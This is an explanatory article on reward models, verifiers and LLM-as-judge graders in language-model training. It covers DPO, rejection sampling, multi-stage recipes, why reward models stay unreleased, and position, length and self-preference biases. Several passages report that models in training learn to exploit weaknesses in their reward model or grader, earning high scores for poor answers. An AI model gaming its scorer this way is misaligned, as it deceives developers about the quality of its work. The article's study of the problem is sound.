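At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the preferred output 20 times as likely as it was and the rejected one half as likely, the log ratios become about 3.0 and −0.69. Multiplying them by a β of 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.30 and −0.07. The predicted probability of the person's choice rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and the loss falls to 0.53.

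DPO still needs the reference model to compute the ratios. A variant called SimPO drops the reference model too and uses the average log probability per token as the implicit reward.

In offline DPO, developers train on a fixed set of labelled pairs, which may contain outputs from other models. If people labelled the pairs, the process uses no reward model. Because the outputs stay the same as the policy changes, the pairs may include few examples of the mistakes it now makes.

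Online DPO avoids this by drawing new pairs from the current policy. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the highest and lowest become the preferred and rejected outputs of a new pair. After an update, the policy generates more. People cannot label outputs quickly enough to keep up, so a reward model or general-purpose grader usually labels them. Developers therefore often still need a reward model for the labels, even though the DPO update itself does not use one.

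Like ordinary human labels, labels made from a reward model's scores record only which of two outputs ranked higher, so a wide gap in score and a narrow one produce the same label. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the labels either.

Developers can also generate outputs once, from the model they are about to train. One stage of Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert worked on, used about 1 million on-policy preference pairs made this way. Chang and colleagues rejected DPO for Rufus-Air because they wanted to apply the reward to the policy's own outputs instead of a fixed dataset. This is a reason to reject offline DPO but not online DPO, which also uses the policy's own outputs.

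### Filtering the training data

Scores can also change the policy by determining which examples it learns from. In rejection sampling, developers use scores to filter the policy's own outputs, and they also filter other models' outputs this way. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had a stronger model demonstrate how to answer questions about videos with software tools. NVIDIA kept the attempts whose answers matched the reference. If an answer was free-form text, a language model had to judge it equivalent to the reference with a stated confidence of at least 0.90. After further checks, 14,169 attempts remained for the new model to imitate.

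Developers also filter prompts. Chang and colleagues dropped prompts that the policy already solved from their reinforcement learning stages, and in most stages they also dropped prompts that it never solved. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar step before reinforcement learning, called "reward profiling".

The benefit of such filtering depends on the training method. Chaudhry removed 27 of 100 prompts because the untrained model had solved them in all or none of eight attempts. Accuracy with GRPO barely changed, from 78.8 to 77.8 per cent, probably because GRPO already ignores groups of attempts with equal rewards. Rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower after filtering, though Chaudhry cautions that re-running an evaluation on a different machine can change the result by nearly as much.

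Training prompts also have to suit the reward model. Chang and colleagues tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a varied set of complex instructions, and found that the reward model could not score the answers consistently. The reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at science and at following instructions. They chose simpler prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference pairs. Training on these still made the policy worse at coding until they removed examples with empty or broken responses. They used only the prompts, not the human labels, because the reward model supplied all the scores.

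### What developers combine

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, using three of the four methods in sequence. According to Lambert, it first ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the results stopped improving. It then used rejection sampling to build a set of about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned the model on a filtered mix. Finally, it ran reinforcement learning again, using verifiers for reasoning and reward models for general preferences.

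Reinforcement learning has since taken a much larger share of the computing. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 5 per cent as many processor-hours as its pretraining. For Beam, from October 2026, reinforcement learning took more than 1.7 times as many processor-hours as pretraining.

Rufus-Air is trained in eight stages. It starts with imitation training, moves to reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then goes through three stages for tool use, and ends with reinforcement learning (GRPO) against a reward model. Chang and colleagues put the reward model last because it is the easiest scorer to exploit, and a late stage gives the model being trained less time to exploit it. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, a public model with 8 billion parameters, and the model being trained had 106 billion.

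This final stage raised the policy's win rate on a set of difficult open-ended prompts from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent, and on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by no more than 1.3 points. A language model judged the responses, so the win rates are weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

NVIDIA has moved away from using the reward model in a separate training stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiers, followed by training on software engineering and then on preferences. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* described mixing these tasks in one run and sending each output to the appropriate verifier or reward model.

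For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained the model from that run further into several specialist models, including one for reasoning. An open general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the reasoning specialist's answers in mathematics and science, while tests scored its code. NVIDIA then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which the final model (the student) writes its own outputs and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist (the teacher). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same technique with more than ten teachers.

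*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a different method for its largest model. The team trained five specialist models with reinforcement learning, using verifiers to score the results, and merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. It then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations to fix the remaining gaps. Two of the team's smaller models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so it added a short stage of preference training on pairs drawn from those repetitive outputs.

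In these newer recipes, scores can shape a released model even if its last stage of training doesn't use them. Training on the scores changes the specialist models, and distillation or merging transfers those changes to the released model. A fault that a specialist picked up from its scorer could reach users the same way.

### Which models survive the run

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists the four models involved in a PPO run.

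| Model | Job during PPO | Do its weights change? | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the outputs | Yes | Goes on to further training or release |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | No further role in the finished policy |
| Value function | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes | No further role in the finished policy |
| Reward model | Scores the outputs | No | Usually stays with the developer, who may reuse it |

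For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward model and value function had 6 billion each. The policy made up slightly less than half of the 362 billion total.

The other methods need fewer models. GRPO drops the value function, and without a KL penalty it needs no reference model either. If a program checks the answers instead of a reward model, the policy can be the only neural network in the run. Offline DPO uses the policy and the reference model. In rejection sampling, the reward model scores the outputs before fine-tuning begins, so it doesn't have to be in memory during fine-tuning.

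The policy can answer users without the other three models because training has already put their influence into its weights. Developers can still reuse a reward model in another training run. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which describes a smaller NVIDIA model for local use, reports training it with the generative reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra.

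## Why are reward models usually not shipped, and when do scorers reach users?

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it let anyone download the base and chat models but withheld the two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, that it had used to train the chat models. OpenAI had likewise released InstructGPT and ChatGPT without their reward models.

A scorer can reach people outside the company that built it when a product runs it while answering users, a company offers its scores as a service, or a developer publishes its weights. All three have happened, but rarely with the reward model used to train a leading company's current chatbot.

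### Why developers keep them

Developers have written much more about how their reward models work than about why they don't release them, so for each likely reason, the table separates the underlying fact from the motive.

| Likely reason | The fact | The motive |
|---|---|---|
| Users want answers, not scores | Common sense | Inferred |
| The policy works without the reward model once training ends | Documented | Inferred |
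| A score means little on its own | Documented | Inferred |
| The reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes | Documented | Inferred |
| Human comparisons are expensive to collect | Documented | Inferred |
| The scores reflect company policy | Documented | Inferred |
| Outsiders could search for outputs that fool it | Documented for models in training | Inferred |
| Writing and scoring several answers makes a product slower and dearer | Documented | Documented for one app |

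A chatbot can do without a reward model. The trained policy can write a cover letter without one, and the user who asked for the letter doesn't want a score, which means little on its own. But this doesn't explain why a company would withhold a reward model from other developers, who can use the scores.

### Reward models go out of date

One explanation is that a reward model works best on outputs from the policy it was built for. Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model, using comparisons of answers that contractors made in weekly batches. As the chat model improved, its answers became less like those the reward models had learned from. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the new answers, so Meta collected fresh comparisons between answers from its latest chat models before each round of training. The result was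 a series of reward models, each suited to a particular version of the chat model.

Meta also tried other developers' reward models on its own data. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model, picked the preferred answer 75.7 per cent of the time on Stanford's SHP dataset, but 52.8 per cent of the time on Meta's helpfulness comparisons, where guessing gives 50. Open Assistant's reward model scored 71.7 per cent on OpenAI's summarisation data and 53.8 per cent on Meta's. Meta's pairs were hard even for its own helpfulness model, which scored 63.2 per cent, so unfamiliar answers explain only part of the drop.

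In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model's accuracy dropped on prompts and responses unlike those in its training data. The model was more sensitive to changes in the responses than in the prompts. This is a problem for anyone who borrows a reward model, because the responses come from the borrower's own policy.

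### Labels, rules and loopholes

The human comparisons used to train a reward model are also expensive to collect. Meta collected more than 1.4 million for Llama 2. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls the collection of high-quality human data "a time-consuming and costly endeavor". A competitor with Meta's reward models could have used their scores without paying for the comparisons. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep reward models private, although the motive is inferred.

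The comparisons also reflected Meta's rules. Contractors followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, so an answer explaining how to make a bomb could count as helpful and still break the safety guidelines. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety model's score if the prompt had a safety tag or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness score. Someone with both reward models could score thousands of borderline answers and work out roughly what Meta's rules allowed.

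Access would also make a scorer's mistakes easier to find. An outsider could generate many answers, keep the highest-scoring ones and check them for bad answers. Models in training already do something similar. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers, warns that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in its grader, earning high scores from the grader but low ones from human experts.

Outsiders could do more harm if the company also uses the scorer to screen answers in the product or to help decide which model to release, because they could prepare outputs that pass. If the company retired the scorer after one training run, outsiders would mainly learn from its mistakes which faults the chatbot might have picked up.

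### Choosing the best reply inside a product

Some products run a reward model while the user waits. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a test of this on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels and other literature, wrote four replies to each message. A reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling.

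Chai labelled replies by what users did next in a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, rather than hiring contractors to compare replies. A reply could count as good if the user kept talking, or if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. The reward model learned to predict the probability of that behaviour, so its output was meaningful even for a single reply.

Irvine and colleagues spent thirty days comparing three versions of the reward model, each built on a small model with 124 million parameters. Each version served its own group of new users, and another group used the chatbot with no reward model. The table shows the changes relative to that last group.

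| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so a company that puts a scorer in its product has to choose carefully what the scorer predicts. Conversation length and return visits both measure engagement, and people may return to a companion app for reasons that have little to do with how good its replies are. The paper is also rough, with placeholders in place of a few results.

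Compared with four candidate replies, eight made conversations 6.9 per cent longer and sixteen made them 13.6 per cent longer, but each doubling doubled the cost of running the chatbot. An artificial delay of one second made conversations 3.0 per cent shorter, and a delay of two seconds made them 6.1 per cent shorter. Irvine and colleagues kept to four replies as a compromise between quality, cost and delay. The reward model had only about a fiftieth as many parameters as the chatbot, so most of the extra cost probably came from generating replies that users never saw.

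The reward model also helped a second chatbot, Pygmalion, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model. In a test of both chatbots, adding the reward model lengthened conversations by about 37 per cent, and switching to Pygmalion lengthened them by about 17 per cent. This suggests that a reward model can still work when the policy changes somewhat, although two chatbots with the same base model may write fairly similar replies. Chai published its models and code, so outside developers could use them.

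Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes a much larger use of the same idea, but Anthropic kept this larger version out of the product. Anthropic tested the model on GPQA, a set of difficult biology, chemistry and physics questions, using the computing equivalent of 256 separate attempts at each question, with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. A "learned scoring model" then picked an answer. Claude scored 84.8 per cent overall and 96.5 per cent in physics.

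A simpler method is to take the answer that appears most often among the attempts. Anthropic found that more attempts kept improving results with the scoring model after they had stopped helping with this kind of voting. But Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that choosing among parallel attempts "isn't available in our newly-deployed model", so the 84.8 per cent result depended on a scorer that customers did not get. Anthropic did not say how it trained the scoring model, or whether it had also used that model to train Claude.

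Best-of-n sampling is hard to detect from outside because users see only the chosen answer. LeVine and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote in 2023 that developers were using reward models on live outputs as well as in training. Developers of closed products may do this more often than they announce.

### Reward models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their reward models in full. NVIDIA released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in June 2024, along with the base and chat models from the same family, under a licence that allows commercial use. NVIDIA said the release was meant to help other developers, especially those who need scores to filter the synthetic data (training data written by a model) they generate.

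NVIDIA trained its own chat model this way, using models to generate over 98 per cent of the data for imitation and preference training. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, half of them for imitation training. The other half, called HelpSteer2, was used to train the reward model and also for preference training. NVIDIA also published HelpSteer2, so it was not trying to protect the human labels behind the reward model.

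Nemotron-4-340B-Reward predicts how people would rate an answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum of these ratings gives an overall reward. Developers can therefore compare answers to different prompts. NVIDIA had one language model answer two sets of prompts, one synthetic and one from real users. The answers to the real prompts received lower helpfulness ratings on average, and NVIDIA concluded that those prompts were harder.

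NVIDIA sells the chips that other companies use to train models, so it may gain more from sharing a reward model than a company that mainly sells a chatbot. This motive is an inference. The report's stated aims are to accelerate research and encourage responsible use.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released eight smaller reward models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The Chinese company Skywork AI built them largely from preferences that were already public. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources and trained on about 26 million of them after checking and filtering. Publishing the models therefore gave away much less private data than publishing Meta's would have.

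People did the first checks, using search engines to verify facts and language models to run and test code. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar ones from the public collection for labelling. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, down to one when it gave the correct choice a probability of 0.9. Eight rounds produced about 1 million pairs. The researchers then processed the remaining tens of millions automatically, without human labelling.

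The users of these models are other developers, such as Amazon, which trained Rufus-Air against the 8-billion-parameter version. Rufus-Air's gains suggest that a reward model trained on broad data can be useful far from its original setting, at least on prompts it can handle.

Liu and colleagues found more evidence of reuse on RewardBench, where 16 of the 20 highest-ranked reward models relied directly or indirectly on the same base model or on very similar training data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had stopped making progress. It also shows how readily developers build on a reward model once it is public. The newer models need less compute to run. The version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion.

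### Graders that customers define

Companies have also sold training that uses scores without selling a reward model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that let customers adapt o4-mini, a reasoning model, to their own tasks. Customers supplied prompts and defined a grader, and OpenAI ran the reinforcement learning. They could then use the adapted model through OpenAI's usual interface.

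Customers could choose from several types of grader. Some checked whether an answer matched a given string, some measured its similarity to a reference answer, and others ran the customer's own Python code. For answers that were hard to check with code, customers could write a prompt asking one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, to score them. They could also combine graders with a formula. The options did not include a reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences.

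In OpenAI's example, a model must answer questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain why. A text match scores the label 1 or 0, and GPT-4o rates the explanation from 0 to 1 against a reference answer and written criteria. The reward is the average of the two scores, so an answer with the right label and an explanation rated 0.75 receives 0.875.

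Customers set the standard of quality, and OpenAI provided the means to train a model on it. The customers' choices mattered at least as much as the training algorithm. OpenAI advised them to use tasks on which experts agreed and which the model was unlikely to get right by guessing. The model also had to succeed some of the time before training.

OpenAI has been closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. In July, OpenAI excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, but OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model its guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning. If OpenAI kept to that date and did not add a replacement, customers have had no model to train with their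 graders since October.

The same graders also worked in OpenAI's Evals platform, where customers could measure a model without training it. OpenAI scheduled that platform's shutdown for 30 November 2026 and pointed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

Microsoft was still offering reinforcement fine-tuning in May 2026 through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Customers supplied the grader, as they did at OpenAI. They could train o4-mini, and some had early access to the method for GPT-5. For evaluation, Microsoft also lists graders that match text, measure similarity, assign categories or prompt a language model for a score.

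### DeepSeek-V4 trains the judge inside the policy

In all these cases the scorer is separate from the model that writes the answers, but DeepSeek combined the two. It released the two *DeepSeek-V4* models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them.

DeepSeek began by training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It first trained each expert to imitate examples from its area, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, guided by what *DeepSeek-V4* calls "reward models tailored to specific success criteria". DeepSeek also trained experts for different amounts of reasoning by varying the penalty for long outputs and the amount of text the model could handle.

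Simple programs and tests could score the tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models. It prepared tasks with rubrics and had a generative reward model judge the attempts.

That generative reward model (GRM) was the policy itself, also called the actor. According to the paper, "the actor network natively functions as the GRM". Such a network might write a travel plan, then be given the plan and a rubric and judge how well the plan meets each criterion. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train both writing and judging, so one set of weights learned both.

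DeepSeek argues that this lets the judge use the policy's full reasoning ability. It reports that the scores were "highly robust" and that the method needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. In the passage, DeepSeek gives no measurements for these claims and does not explain how it scored the judgments during training.

DeepSeek did not simply release one of these experts. It combined them into a single student through on-policy distillation, as NVIDIA did with its specialists. The loss adds up the differences between the student's token probabilities and each teacher's, giving each teacher a weight:

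loss = sum over teachers of (weight × KL divergence of the student from that teacher)

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the student also gave each token 0.5. DeepSeek made this comparison across its whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. A common shortcut uses only the token the student wrote, but DeepSeek found the resulting estimates noisy and often unstable in training.

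The previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, had gone through a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, and distillation replaced that stage entirely.

Distillation makes it harder to say whether the released weights contain the judge, because the released model is a student distilled from the experts that learned to judge. The student practised judging directly only if its prompts included judging tasks, which DeepSeek's account of distillation doesn't mention. It probably inherited part of the ability anyway, since judging uses the same knowledge and reasoning as answering.

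Other developers can use the released models as judges, as NVIDIA did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But any capable language model can serve as a general-purpose grader, so NVIDIA's use doesn't show that the model's judging skill came from DeepSeek's special training. Reproducing DeepSeek's own scores would also require its rubrics and judging prompts, which are not part of the weights.

### Moderation classifiers are built for products

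Many products routinely run another kind of scorer, a moderation classifier, which checks whether a user's message or a model's output belongs to a category such as violence or self-harm. The product can then block it, show a warning or send it for review. Outside developers can directly use OpenAI's omni-moderation classifier, which the company lists as the replacement for its older text-moderation models.

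Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a classifier with a narrower job. It responds to possible prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that Claude may encounter on a web page while operating a computer. Together with new training and new standing instructions for Claude, the classifier raised the share of attacks prevented from 74 to 88 per cent. Anthropic deployed this classifier but kept the scoring model from its GPQA tests out of the product.

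A moderation classifier and a Bradley-Terry reward model may both be language models with a small head that outputs a number. But the classifier judges each text separately, so its cut-off must work across all kinds of prompts, while the reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt correctly.

Meta's safety reward model came close to being a classifier. At the cut-off of 0.15 that Meta used in reinforcement learning, 89 per cent of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers in the test set. In training, the cut-off only determined which reward model's score was used. A product that used the same cut-off to block answers would let 45 per cent of the unsafe answers through. A higher cut-off would catch more of them but also block more safe answers.

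### What "not shipped" means

"Not shipped" can mean that a scorer doesn't run in the product or that outsiders can't use it. These don't always go together.

| Scorer | Does it run while users get answers? | Can outsiders use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's reward models | No | No |
| Chai's reward models | Yes, in the 2023 tests | Yes, Chai published models and code |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scoring model | No, at launch | No |
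| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2 | Only if a developer adds them to a product | Yes, as downloads |
| Graders for OpenAI's fine-tuning service | No | Customers defined their own, but the service is closing |
| DeepSeek-V4's judge | DeepSeek describes it only in training | Probably in part, through the released model |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | Yes, where a developer adds it | Yes, as a service |

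Some reward models are released, but a company seldom gives outsiders the one that trained its current chatbot. That model's scores affect the answers people get from the chatbot, but they can't use the model to score an answer themselves. The reward models that other developers can download were usually built for sharing.

If more developers follow DeepSeek and train the policy to judge, they may have no separate reward model to withhold. A company could then publish all of its chatbot's weights without publishing the rubrics that defined a good answer.

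## How does a trained reward model differ from a general-purpose model used as a grader?

Developers train a reward model on labelled examples, so its standard of quality is in its weights. A general-purpose grader gets part of its standard from a prompt, but it still relies on its own weights to interpret that prompt, for example to decide what counts as a clear answer. If developers decide that answers should be shorter, they need new comparisons and more training to change a reward model, but they may need only one new sentence in a grader's prompt.

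Generative reward models fall in between. Developers train them to judge, but they answer in text and usually follow a prompt as well.

| Property | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model | General-purpose grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the standard is | In the weights | Mostly in the weights, partly in the prompt | In the prompt, interpreted by the weights |
| How developers change it | New labels and retraining | Retraining, with some room to edit the prompt | Rewriting the prompt |
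| Form of output | One number | Text containing a score or a choice | Text containing a score or a choice |
| What it judges | Usually one output at a time | One output or several | One output or several |
| Readable reasons | None | Usually, but not always sound | Usually, but not always sound |
| Same result each time | Yes | Only with random sampling off, and not always then | Only with random sampling off, and not always then |
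| Position bias | None if it scores outputs separately | Possible | Possible |
| Cost of a judgment | One pass through the network | Up to thousands of generated tokens | Up to thousands of generated tokens, often from a larger model |

Rewriting a grader's prompt can change its verdicts a good deal. *Judging the Judges* compared graders with human labels on 400 pairs of answers. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step before deciding raised its agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points. Adding five criteria to the prompt and running it twice, once with the answers in each order, brought the gain to 11.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained too little to rule out chance.

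Developers can also automate the rewriting of a grader's prompt. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) describes a generator and a detector that compete to refine the prompt. The resulting grader gave only scores of 0 or 1, but small models trained on those scores generally wrote better than models trained against a reward model.

### The judge prompt of 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point for this kind of grading. In the basic version, GPT-4 read a question and two answers, then picked the better answer or declared a tie. In other versions, it scored a single answer or received a reference answer to compare against. To test the method, the researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast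 about 3,000 votes on the answers.

On the first part of each question, GPT-4 and a human voter picked the same winner 85 per cent of the time, and two human voters did so 81 per cent of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. When both are counted as ties, agreement was 66 per cent between GPT-4 and people and 63 per cent between people.

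When voters' choices differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. The voters called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent. The explanations may have included points the voters had missed, or they may have been persuasive because they were fluent.

Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

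κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If two verdicts are equally common, chance gives 50 per cent agreement, so 85 per cent agreement becomes a kappa of 0.70. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose graders, including several released that spring. The best on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched human choices 84.9 per cent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Ties probably explain part of the gap between 0.51 and 0.70, because the 84.9 per cent figure excludes them.

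Newer models are only slightly better than older ones at predicting human preferences on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched 83.2 per cent of human choices, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, matched 84.8 per cent. Models may have little room to improve on this test, since two people agree only about 81 per cent of the time.

In 2023, GPT-4, acting as a grader, accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including some to problems it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to 3 in 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively better, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the right answer 66.7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6 per cent.

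### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues tested position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then showed each pair to three graders in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 per cent and Claude-v1 in 23.8 per cent. When the verdict changed, the grader had usually favoured whichever answer came first. Their remedy, now common, is to ask in both orders and declare a winner only if the verdicts match, which doubles the number of grading calls.

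Later studies disagree about how much of the bias remains, partly because they test for it differently. *Judging the Judges* calls it negligible in five newer models, but it tested them on pairs of identical answers. This is an easy test, since even the graders of 2023 returned ties on identical answers.

Norman and colleagues had models compare real MT-Bench answers and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen therefore picked the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time. Larger models were usually less biased, but GPT-5.4 had a gap of 8.3 points and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini only 1.3.

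The bias also depends on the task. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell a research design from a copy with a planted flaw. Models often chose the original in one order but not the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most affected, despite its near-perfect result on MT-Bench. When it succeeded in only one order, it named the planted flaw in its written reasons 92.0 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was able to find the flaw but that the order of the designs could prevent it from doing so.

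*BayesJudge* (2026) found something similar with Claude Haiku 4.5, for which Norman and colleagues had measured a modest gap of 4.1 points. When Haiku compared pairs of summaries in both orders, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs, and its choices in them were less one-sided.

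Small models remain unreliable graders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76 per cent for Llama 3 8B. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no position bias in models that reason before answering. However, it tested them on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, not on judging.

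A scalar reward model that scores each output separately can't have this bias, because it never receives two outputs together.

### Length, style and self-preference

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 repeat each list in different words, adding no new information. As graders, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the longer answers better than the originals 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for GPT-4.

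Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders, but they used ordinary answers, which differ in much more than length. *Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other with no real gain in content. It subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the short version. The sample is small, but this method tests more directly whether graders favor padding.

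Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five graders strongly preferred text with markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bullets and bold type) to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Those four chose the markdown version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57 per cent of the time.

Trained reward models can be just as susceptible to style. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer can tell good content from attractive style. A leading 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer 46.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1, with only a prompt, picked it 78.9 per cent of the time.

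Self-preference is hard to measure because a grader may favour its own answers when they are better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to determine whether the models were biased towards themselves.

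Later studies tried to separate a grader's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a grader gives its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a grader votes for its own wrong answers more often than for those of an equally capable model. Voting for its own wrong answer isn't enough to show bias, because a question that a model can't answer is probably also hard for it to grade.

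Results on self-preference in AI graders are still mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed clues from writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the graders didn't know whose selection they were judging. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

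The bias seems more persistent with written text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when graders checked answers against written criteria. One explanation is that graders favour any text they find predictable, and their own text is the most predictable to them. Among the most predictable answers, the measure of self-preference was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health questions, where 1 would mean none, so predictability may explain most of the effect for health but not for programming.

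### One score or a comparison

Scoring each output separately is more convenient for reinforcement learning than comparing outputs in pairs, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of outputs. Eight outputs for one prompt need eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 judgments, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders.

However, graders seem to be better at comparing than at scoring. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had a stronger and a weaker grader assess descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings. The stronger grader ranked them more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because its scores bunched at the extremes. It gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9. About half of the pairs formed from its scores were ties, compared with 2.7 per cent of its rankings.

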